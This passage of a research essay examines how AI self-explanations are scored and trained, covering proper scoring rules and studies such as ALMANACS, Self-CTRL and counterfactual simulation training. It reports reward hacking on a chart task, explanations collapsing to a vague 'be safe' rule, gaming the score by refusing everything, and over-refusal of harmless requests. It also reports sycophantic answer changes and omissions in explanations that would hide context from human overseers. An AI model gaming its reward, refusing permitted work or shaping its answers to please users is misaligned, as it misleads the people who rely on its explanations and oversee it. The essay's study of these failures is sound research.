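Suppose a simulator knows which animals can fly but not whether the model knows this. Without an explanation, the simulator gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the two rewordings of the sparrow question and 0.6 on the other eight questions. When an explanation implies an answer, the simulator gives that answer a probability of 0.95. The model gives the same answer each time it is asked a given question, so the log loss and the KL divergence are equal.

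| Explanation | Average loss (nats) | Gain over no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | – |
| A: "Sparrows can fly." | 0.58 | 0 |
| B: "Birds fly unless their kind is flightless." | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| C: "All birds can fly." | 1.11 | −0.53 |
| D: "I weigh the relevant facts about the animal." | 0.58 | 0 |
| "Most birds can fly." | 0.32 | 0.27 |

For the last row, the simulator assigns a probability of 0.8 to "yes" for eagles and gulls and to "no" for the three flightless birds, since the model evidently treats some birds as exceptions. The hedged explanation now gets most of the credit that B gets, and C's overstatement makes it score lower than saying nothing would. A and D both score zero without a special rule to exclude them.

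These figures depend heavily on how confident the simulator is. If it used 0.99 instead of 0.95 whenever an explanation implied an answer, B's loss would fall only to 0.20, while C's would rise to 1.58. If it were completely certain, C's loss would be infinite. Experimenters using log loss must therefore limit how extreme a forecast can be, and the limit they choose partly determines how bad a misleading explanation looks. The Brier score avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1 on a yes/no question.

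### ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (2023) is an early benchmark that scores explanations with probabilistic forecasts. It consists of yes/no questions about scenarios on twelve topics, such as ethical reasoning and the behaviour of advanced AI. The researchers filled in templates to produce the scenarios and made the test questions differ systematically from the training questions, so that explanations had to apply beyond familiar cases. GPT-4 forecast the probability that the model under test would say yes, and the main score was the KL divergence.

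The benchmark compared several kinds of explanation, including reasons written by a model and lists of the words that mattered most to its answer. None of them beat the control condition without explanations when averaged over the twelve topics.

This result has limited relevance to a chatbot's explanation of a single answer. For each test question, GPT-4 saw ten similar training questions with explanations, but no explanation for the test question itself. The benchmark therefore measures whether a collection of explanations helps a reader learn a model's general behavior. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the reader gets one explanation and applies it to variations on the same question. A reader who has seen ten of the model's answers may also have less to learn from explanations than one who has seen a single answer.

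### Later results

Explanations have done better in some later studies, including the one by Mayne and colleagues and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. But the simulators in these two studies gave single answers, so the results don't show how explanations affected the simulators' confidence.

Karvonen and colleagues asked five simulators for the probability that an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Explanations from models that hadn't been trained to explain themselves didn't improve any simulator's predictions. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from Mayne's because Mayne's models classified short structured records, while their own models showed unusual behaviour or made mistakes on open-ended prompts.

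One of their cases shows how a misleading explanation can worsen a forecast. A model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought gave the show being a big hit as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the beginning of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the stated reason might have forecast a 0.9 chance that the model would still pick it, which has a KL divergence of 1.62 nats from the observed rate. A forecast of 0.5 would have had a divergence of only 0.30 nats.

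For their main results, however, Karvonen and colleagues reported accuracy and AUROC, neither of which is a strictly proper score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one. It measures only how well the forecasts rank the claims, so halving every forecast wouldn't change it.

A predictor can have a high AUROC but low accuracy. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits to a wide range of prompts would affect its behaviour. They then asked it to predict whether its verdict on a personal dispute would change if the user hadn't stated an opinion, a kind of question it hadn't been trained on. It predicted a change in 11% of the cases where the verdict would change and in none of the others, for an accuracy of about 56%. The researchers note that its accuracy was well below what its AUROC would support,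 because it so rarely predicted a change. A strictly proper score would penalise forecasts that are consistently too low, even if they rank the claims well.

A strictly proper score might also change how we interpret older results. In the human study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised accuracy by two points and confidence by much more. The study's five-point confidence scale doesn't translate into probabilities, but if people had given their chosen answer a probability of 0.65 before reading the explanations and 0.9 afterwards, their average log loss would have risen from 0.67 to 0.91. The explanations would then have made their forecasts worse despite the small gain in accuracy.

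### Can simulators give good probabilities?

A simulator is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score. This is an incentive for a person who wants a high score, but not for a language model that only receives a prompt, so the rule doesn't make a simulator calibrated. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) points out that these rules are also useful for evaluating statistical models, since a model still gets the best expected score when its probabilities match the true ones. But an overconfident simulator's score reflects its overconfidence as well as the quality of the explanation.

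An experimenter can use a separate set of questions to correct the simulator's forecasts. For example, if forecasts of 0.95 come true only 80% of the time on those questions, the experimenter can replace each 0.95 with 0.8. This correction makes sense when the simulator is only a measuring instrument, but less so when it stands in for human readers. Explanations can make people overconfident too, and the correction would remove that harm from the score.

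### Finding the model's probabilities

To calculate a KL divergence, the experimenter also needs the model's answer probabilities. If the model's weights are downloadable, they can usually read the probability of each possible answer directly. Siegel and colleagues (2025) note that these probabilities aren't always available for proprietary models. They also found that models tend to be more confident in their answers when they write an explanation first, because the answer then depends on that explanation. The probability of "yes" after one chain of thought can therefore be close to 1 even if the model would often reach "no" on other runs.

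Running the model repeatedly avoids both problems but takes more compute. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each prompt in their evaluation. If the true probability is 0.9, an estimate from 30 responses has a standard error of about 0.05.

An experimenter can compare explanations without knowing the model's probabilities. One sampled answer is enough to calculate the log loss, and the part of the loss that comes from the model's randomness is the same on average for every explanation. However, single samples make the comparison noisy. If the model says yes with probability 0.9, a forecast of 0.5 will score better than a forecast of 0.8 whenever the model says no, which is one time in ten. An experimenter who can sample only 300 answers might do better to sample one for each of 300 questions than 30 for each of 10, since more questions also test the explanation more widely.

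The model's exact probabilities may also matter little in practice. Siegel and colleagues compared two versions of their word-insertion test, one that used the size of the change in the model's probabilities and one that only recorded whether its answer changed. Scores from the simpler version accounted for 92% of the variation in scores from the other. Those scores measure whether explanations mention influential words, so the finding may not apply to forecasts. Even if it does, we would still need the simulator's probabilities to distinguish a cautious forecast from a confident one.

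### Baselines and breadth

A loss is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which a simulator forecasts people's decisions about a text rather than a model's answers. With explanations, the simulator had a log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for always forecasting 0.5. But a simulator trained on the texts alone reached 0.62, so the explanations accounted for 0.12 of the 0.19 improvement.

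Forecast scores also don't measure breadth by themselves. B scores well above A in the sparrow example because most of the questions are about other birds. If the only questions were the two rewordings, neither explanation would gain anything, since the simulator already expected a yes to both. A list of the model's answers would beat B, as it did with precision and generality, unless the experimenter replaced the original ten questions with new ones.

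Adding up the gains instead of averaging them keeps irrelevant questions from lowering the score. If the experimenter adds ninety questions about cooking, B's average gain falls from 0.35 to 0.035 nats, but its total gain stays at 3.5 because the explanation doesn't change the forecasts for the new questions. Rewordings of a question that the explanation helps with do increase the total, so the experimenter still has to decide which questions are different enough to count separately.

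## What happens when models are trained on such scores

When researchers use a score only to evaluate a model, the score doesn't change the explanations the model writes, so a loophole matters only if those explanations happen to exploit it. Training is a harder test of the score because it changes what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several explanations, a scoring method rates each one, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. After enough rounds, the model can end up regularly exploiting a loophole that it rarely used at first.

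In the sparrow example, training on precision alone would make C ("All birds can fly") rarer. But it would not reward B ("Birds fly unless their kind is flightless") more than A ("Sparrows can fly"), which is easier to write because it only restates the answer.

Training can raise a model's reward much more than the quality of its answers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while its accuracy rose by a factor of 1.1.

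The model can also raise its score by changing its answers to fit its explanations, for example by claiming that penguins can fly.

### Explanation-consistency finetuning

Chen and colleagues followed their original study with a training method called explanation-consistency finetuning, which uses imitation instead of a reward. GPT-4 reads a question and an explanation and writes follow-up questions. Claude 2 answers them in line with the explanation, and the model under test, Llama 2 13B, learns to imitate those answers.

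Average precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets that supplied the training questions, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets, it rose by a little over three points, a relative gain of 4.5%.

Some of this came from better explanations. In the example about *The Flash*, the model stopped overgeneralising. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*, the model gave the same two release dates before and after training, but the explanation's precision rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the answers to the related questions had changed.

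The changed answers may be right. But Claude 2 had instructions to stick to the explanation even if its claims were wrong, so an explanation like C could teach the model that penguins can fly. Accuracy rose by two to three points on average, though it fell on three of the seven unseen datasets. When Llama 2 generated its own training data for StrategyQA, precision rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

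The researchers didn't measure generality, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from narrower explanations. They did check whether a model could raise its precision by writing longer or shorter explanations, and found no correlation between length and precision. But length is a poor measure of generality, as A and C are almost equally long.

### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

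*Self-CTRL* uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions of itself agree with what it does. In its first experiment, an explanation can't be vague. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 100 named coins with different biases. For half of the coins, the model saw only flip results, and it learned to produce similar flips but couldn't state the bias.

They then had the model state each coin's probability of heads, and rewarded it with the average log likelihood of flips it had produced itself. This reward is the log loss with the sign reversed, so it is highest when the model accurately reports how often its own flips came up heads. If a coin came up heads 80 times out of 100, stating 0.8 gets a reward of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a noncommittal 0.5 and −0.93 for an overconfident 0.99.

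This stage raised the R² between stated and actual biases from 0.24 to 0.64 on ten coins that the researchers had kept out of it. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average bias every time. A model that had learned the true biases of all the other coins reached only 0.62.

In the second experiment, the explanations are rules in ordinary language. The model responds to a request, such as one for harsh comebacks to use on school bullies. It also writes a rule describing how it handles requests of that general kind. It doesn't see the rule when it responds or the response when it writes the rule, so it can't copy one from the other.

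Language-model judges then score whether the response follows the rule. In explanation training, the model writes eight rules, and the judges compare each with the model's most probable response. In behaviour training, the model writes eight responses, and the judges compare each with the model's most probable rule. The researchers also tried mixing the two kinds of training.

### The collapse to "be safe"

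When the researchers optimised this score naively, the model often reported that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. A refusal and a helpful answer can both count as safe, so this rule is consistent with nearly anything the model does. D ("I weigh the relevant facts about the animal") has the same flaw, but here the model learned to give such an explanation through training.

The researchers' first remedy was a more demanding prompt, which requires the model to state what it will not write, what it will write and under what conditions, using concrete, testable criteria. They also sorted 46 overlapping principles into ten broader categories, because one general principle had fit many kinds of request.

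They also replaced the single judge with a jury of eight copies of the original Llama model, each given different instructions. Four jurors each favour one of utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics, and the other four each reject one of these views. The reward is the average probability the jurors give to "yes, the response complies". The jurors should disagree about vague rules, so those rules should rarely get full marks.

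This only helps when the response is contentious. If all eight jurors approve of it, "be safe" passes unanimously.

The jurors also answer an easier question than a simulator does. They judge only whether a response complies with the rule, and a response can comply with a rule that would not have let anyone predict it. The researchers had wanted jurors to estimate how likely each response was under the rule, but the estimates varied too little to train on, and it was hard to stop jurors from judging whether the response was good. The researchers consider asking about compliance instead to be the method's biggest limitation.

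The model can also exploit the score by claiming that it refuses everything and then refusing everything. During behaviour training, an additional judge therefore lowers the reward for refusals that the rule doesn't call for, and the researchers mix in ordinary instruction-following examples. When they train only the explanations or only the behaviour, they also penalise drift in the other, so that explanation training, for example, doesn't change the model's behaviour.

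### Why the data need refusals

None of these measures helps if the model complies with every request in the training data. Suppose one rule is "I refuse requests for help with anything unsafe" and another is "I refuse to explain how to make explosives, but I discuss how fireworks work". If the model helps with ten requests about gardening and homework, both rules fit all ten responses. The data need a request about explosives that the model refuses and one about fireworks that it answers to separate the rules. The specific rule predicts both responses, while the vague one leaves jurors to decide whether fireworks are unsafe.

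The researchers had this problem with Qwen3-8B, which complied with most of the requests. Its jurors were nearly unanimous from the start, and the consistency score rose to about 0.8, but the trained rules did little to help predict refusals. They recommend adding requests that the model refuses, especially borderline ones, but leave this to future work.

In a related project, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did balance their data. They inserted a word or a hint into each question and rewarded the model for mentioning it if and only if it had changed the answer. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about a man who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the model's view of his motive. The insertion changed the answer in exactly half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would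 earn only half the available reward. The correlation between mentioning an insertion and being influenced by it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66.

Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions mattered, and they didn't update these labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels.

### What Self-CTRL achieved

The main results of *Self-CTRL* for Llama come from two tests that use Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, Gemini reads a rule and writes new requests that the model should refuse or answer if the rule is accurate. In the second, Gemini predicts the model's responses to 400 borderline requests with and without the rule. These predictions give an NSG, which is the share of the possible improvement over no explanation that the rule achieves.

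| Training | Refused when the rule implied refusal | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 |
| Explanations only | 92% | 0.81 |
| Mixed | 91% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour only | 62% | −0.29 |

The rise from 36% to 92% is large, but the requests in this test depend on the rule, and explanation training changed the rules in a particular direction, as one example shows. A user wanted a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over project priorities. Before training, the model's rule for requests about AI identity and control was that it wouldn't make explicit statements about its inner workings. After training, the rule for that category was that it wouldn't explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. The model wrote the policy both times, but the jury's score rose from 0 to 1.

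Rules like this make refusals easier to predict. To test a trained rule against explaining identity theft, Gemini wrote a request asking how to get someone's Social Security number from their name and date of birth. Most safety-trained models would refuse that. Gemini's instructions were to write requests close to the boundary, but the boundary itself had moved to more extreme cases.

The NSG result is stronger evidence because Gemini wrote the 400 requests without seeing the rules. Gemini's accuracy without a rule was about 73% both before and after explanation training, so an NSG of 0.81 implies that its accuracy with a rule rose from about 71% to 95%. The trained rules clearly contained useful information, but it may have been mostly that the model refuses only extreme requests. One fixed sentence could tell a reader that, so giving the simulator such a sentence would be a good additional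 baseline.

Behaviour training instead reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 15.0% to 0.5%, compared with 3.5% after mixed training. But behaviour training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10% and lowered NSG to −0.29.

The researchers attribute the low NSG mainly to the baseline. The untrained rules were vague, so training the model to follow them made it behave like a generic, well-behaved assistant, which Gemini could predict without any rule. Gemini's accuracy without a rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Working back from the NSG gives an accuracy of about 72% with a rule, almost the same as before training. Against the old baseline of 73.0%, that accuracy would have given an NSG of only about −0.03.

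A more predictable model therefore got a worse score, though its rules were roughly as useful as before. But the higher baseline doesn't fully explain the worse score, because Gemini predicted better without the rules than with them, so the rules were misleading it about the new behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

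### Training chains of thought

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* applies a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It uses two kinds of counterfactuals. In the cue-based kind, the original question contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option, and the counterfactual is the same question without the cue. In the generic kind, a language model writes a related question, such as one that asks for the least of something instead of the most. The researchers drop generic questions on which the simulator and the model agree.

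The training works like this:

1. The model answers both questions.
2. One simulator predicts the counterfactual answer from the original question, reasoning and answer. Another does so without the reasoning.
3. If the first simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets the answer right.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Examples count five times as much if the reasoning corrected a wrong prediction or spoiled a right one.

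The extra weight builds the no-explanation baseline into training. Simulators that don't see the reasoning rarely guess that a cue changed the answer, so the reasoning helps most in those cases. But giving these cases more weight also trains the model to produce their answers, which follow the cue. A weight above five can make the model easier to sway. At five, susceptibility to cues stayed roughly constant in large models.

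The score for cues is the square root of the product of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue that mattered, and how often it rules out one that didn't. Reasoning that presents every cue as mattering, or none, therefore scores zero. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by about 35 points on a general knowledge test and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agrees with her without mentioning that her opinion influenced it. After training, it reasons that it would answer yes, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no.

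Anyone monitoring a model for flattery would want to know this. But the reasoning is also a very narrow explanation that happens to contain the answer to the only counterfactual in the test, which is the same question without her opinion.

On generic counterfactuals, the main reported gain was only 2 points of accuracy. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from answers that were easier to predict even without the reasoning. On the other two, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. There was no gain on the general knowledge test.

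The figures of 35 and 2 points use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, Karvonen and colleagues take the gap as evidence that strong results with planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general. Another experiment in the same paper suggests a reason. When the researchers put the cue in the counterfactual instead of the original question, the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. It had to guess which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator. A generic counterfactual can change almost anything in the original question, so the model faces a similar problem.

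A model can also learn the form of a good explanation without learning when it applies. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to imitate detailed reports on which edits had changed their behaviour. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to explain its verdicts on personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. Before training, it almost never mentioned the opinion. Afterwards, it cited the opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B distinguished the two kinds of case better, at 61% and 31%.

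### Does any method reward breadth?

None of these methods rewards generality or coverage. Explanation-consistency finetuning takes its follow-up questions from the explanation itself, so a narrow explanation leads to narrow questions. Cheah and colleagues' reward depends on a single insertion, and their trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers call this behavior risk-averse and warn that these explanations may leave out context that human overseers need.

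*Self-CTRL* comes closest to training a model on both precision and generality. The model writes a rule for a whole category without knowing which request will test it, so a rule about a single request should rarely be rewarded. The jurors are also told to vote no if the rule concerns a different topic from the request. If they applied this strictly, the average reward would be the share of requests that the rule both covers and gets right, which is precision multiplied by coverage.

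In practice they didn't, since the rule about credit cards and suicide got full marks on a request for a company policy. This may be because the trained rules begin by repeating the category description, which makes them look relevant.

Adding generality directly to the reward would favour lists and sweeping claims. With the similarities assumed earlier, the sum of precision and generality is 1.38 for B, 1.05 for A and 0.95 for C. "All animals can fly" gets 1.10, more than A or C, and the list of individual answers gets 1.50, more than B.

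A safer reward would measure how much an explanation improves a simulator's log loss, compared with no explanation, on questions drawn from a fixed pool only after the model has written the explanation. Lists and vague explanations would then get little or no reward. The model's ordinary answers would have to stay fixed, which seems feasible, since Karvonen and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's behaviour almost unchanged with a penalty on 1% of training examples.

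The questions in the pool would still have to be predictable enough for the model to identify what needs explaining. If they can vary in any way, as they did when the model had to guess the cue, the reward depends largely on luck, so training has little to reinforce.
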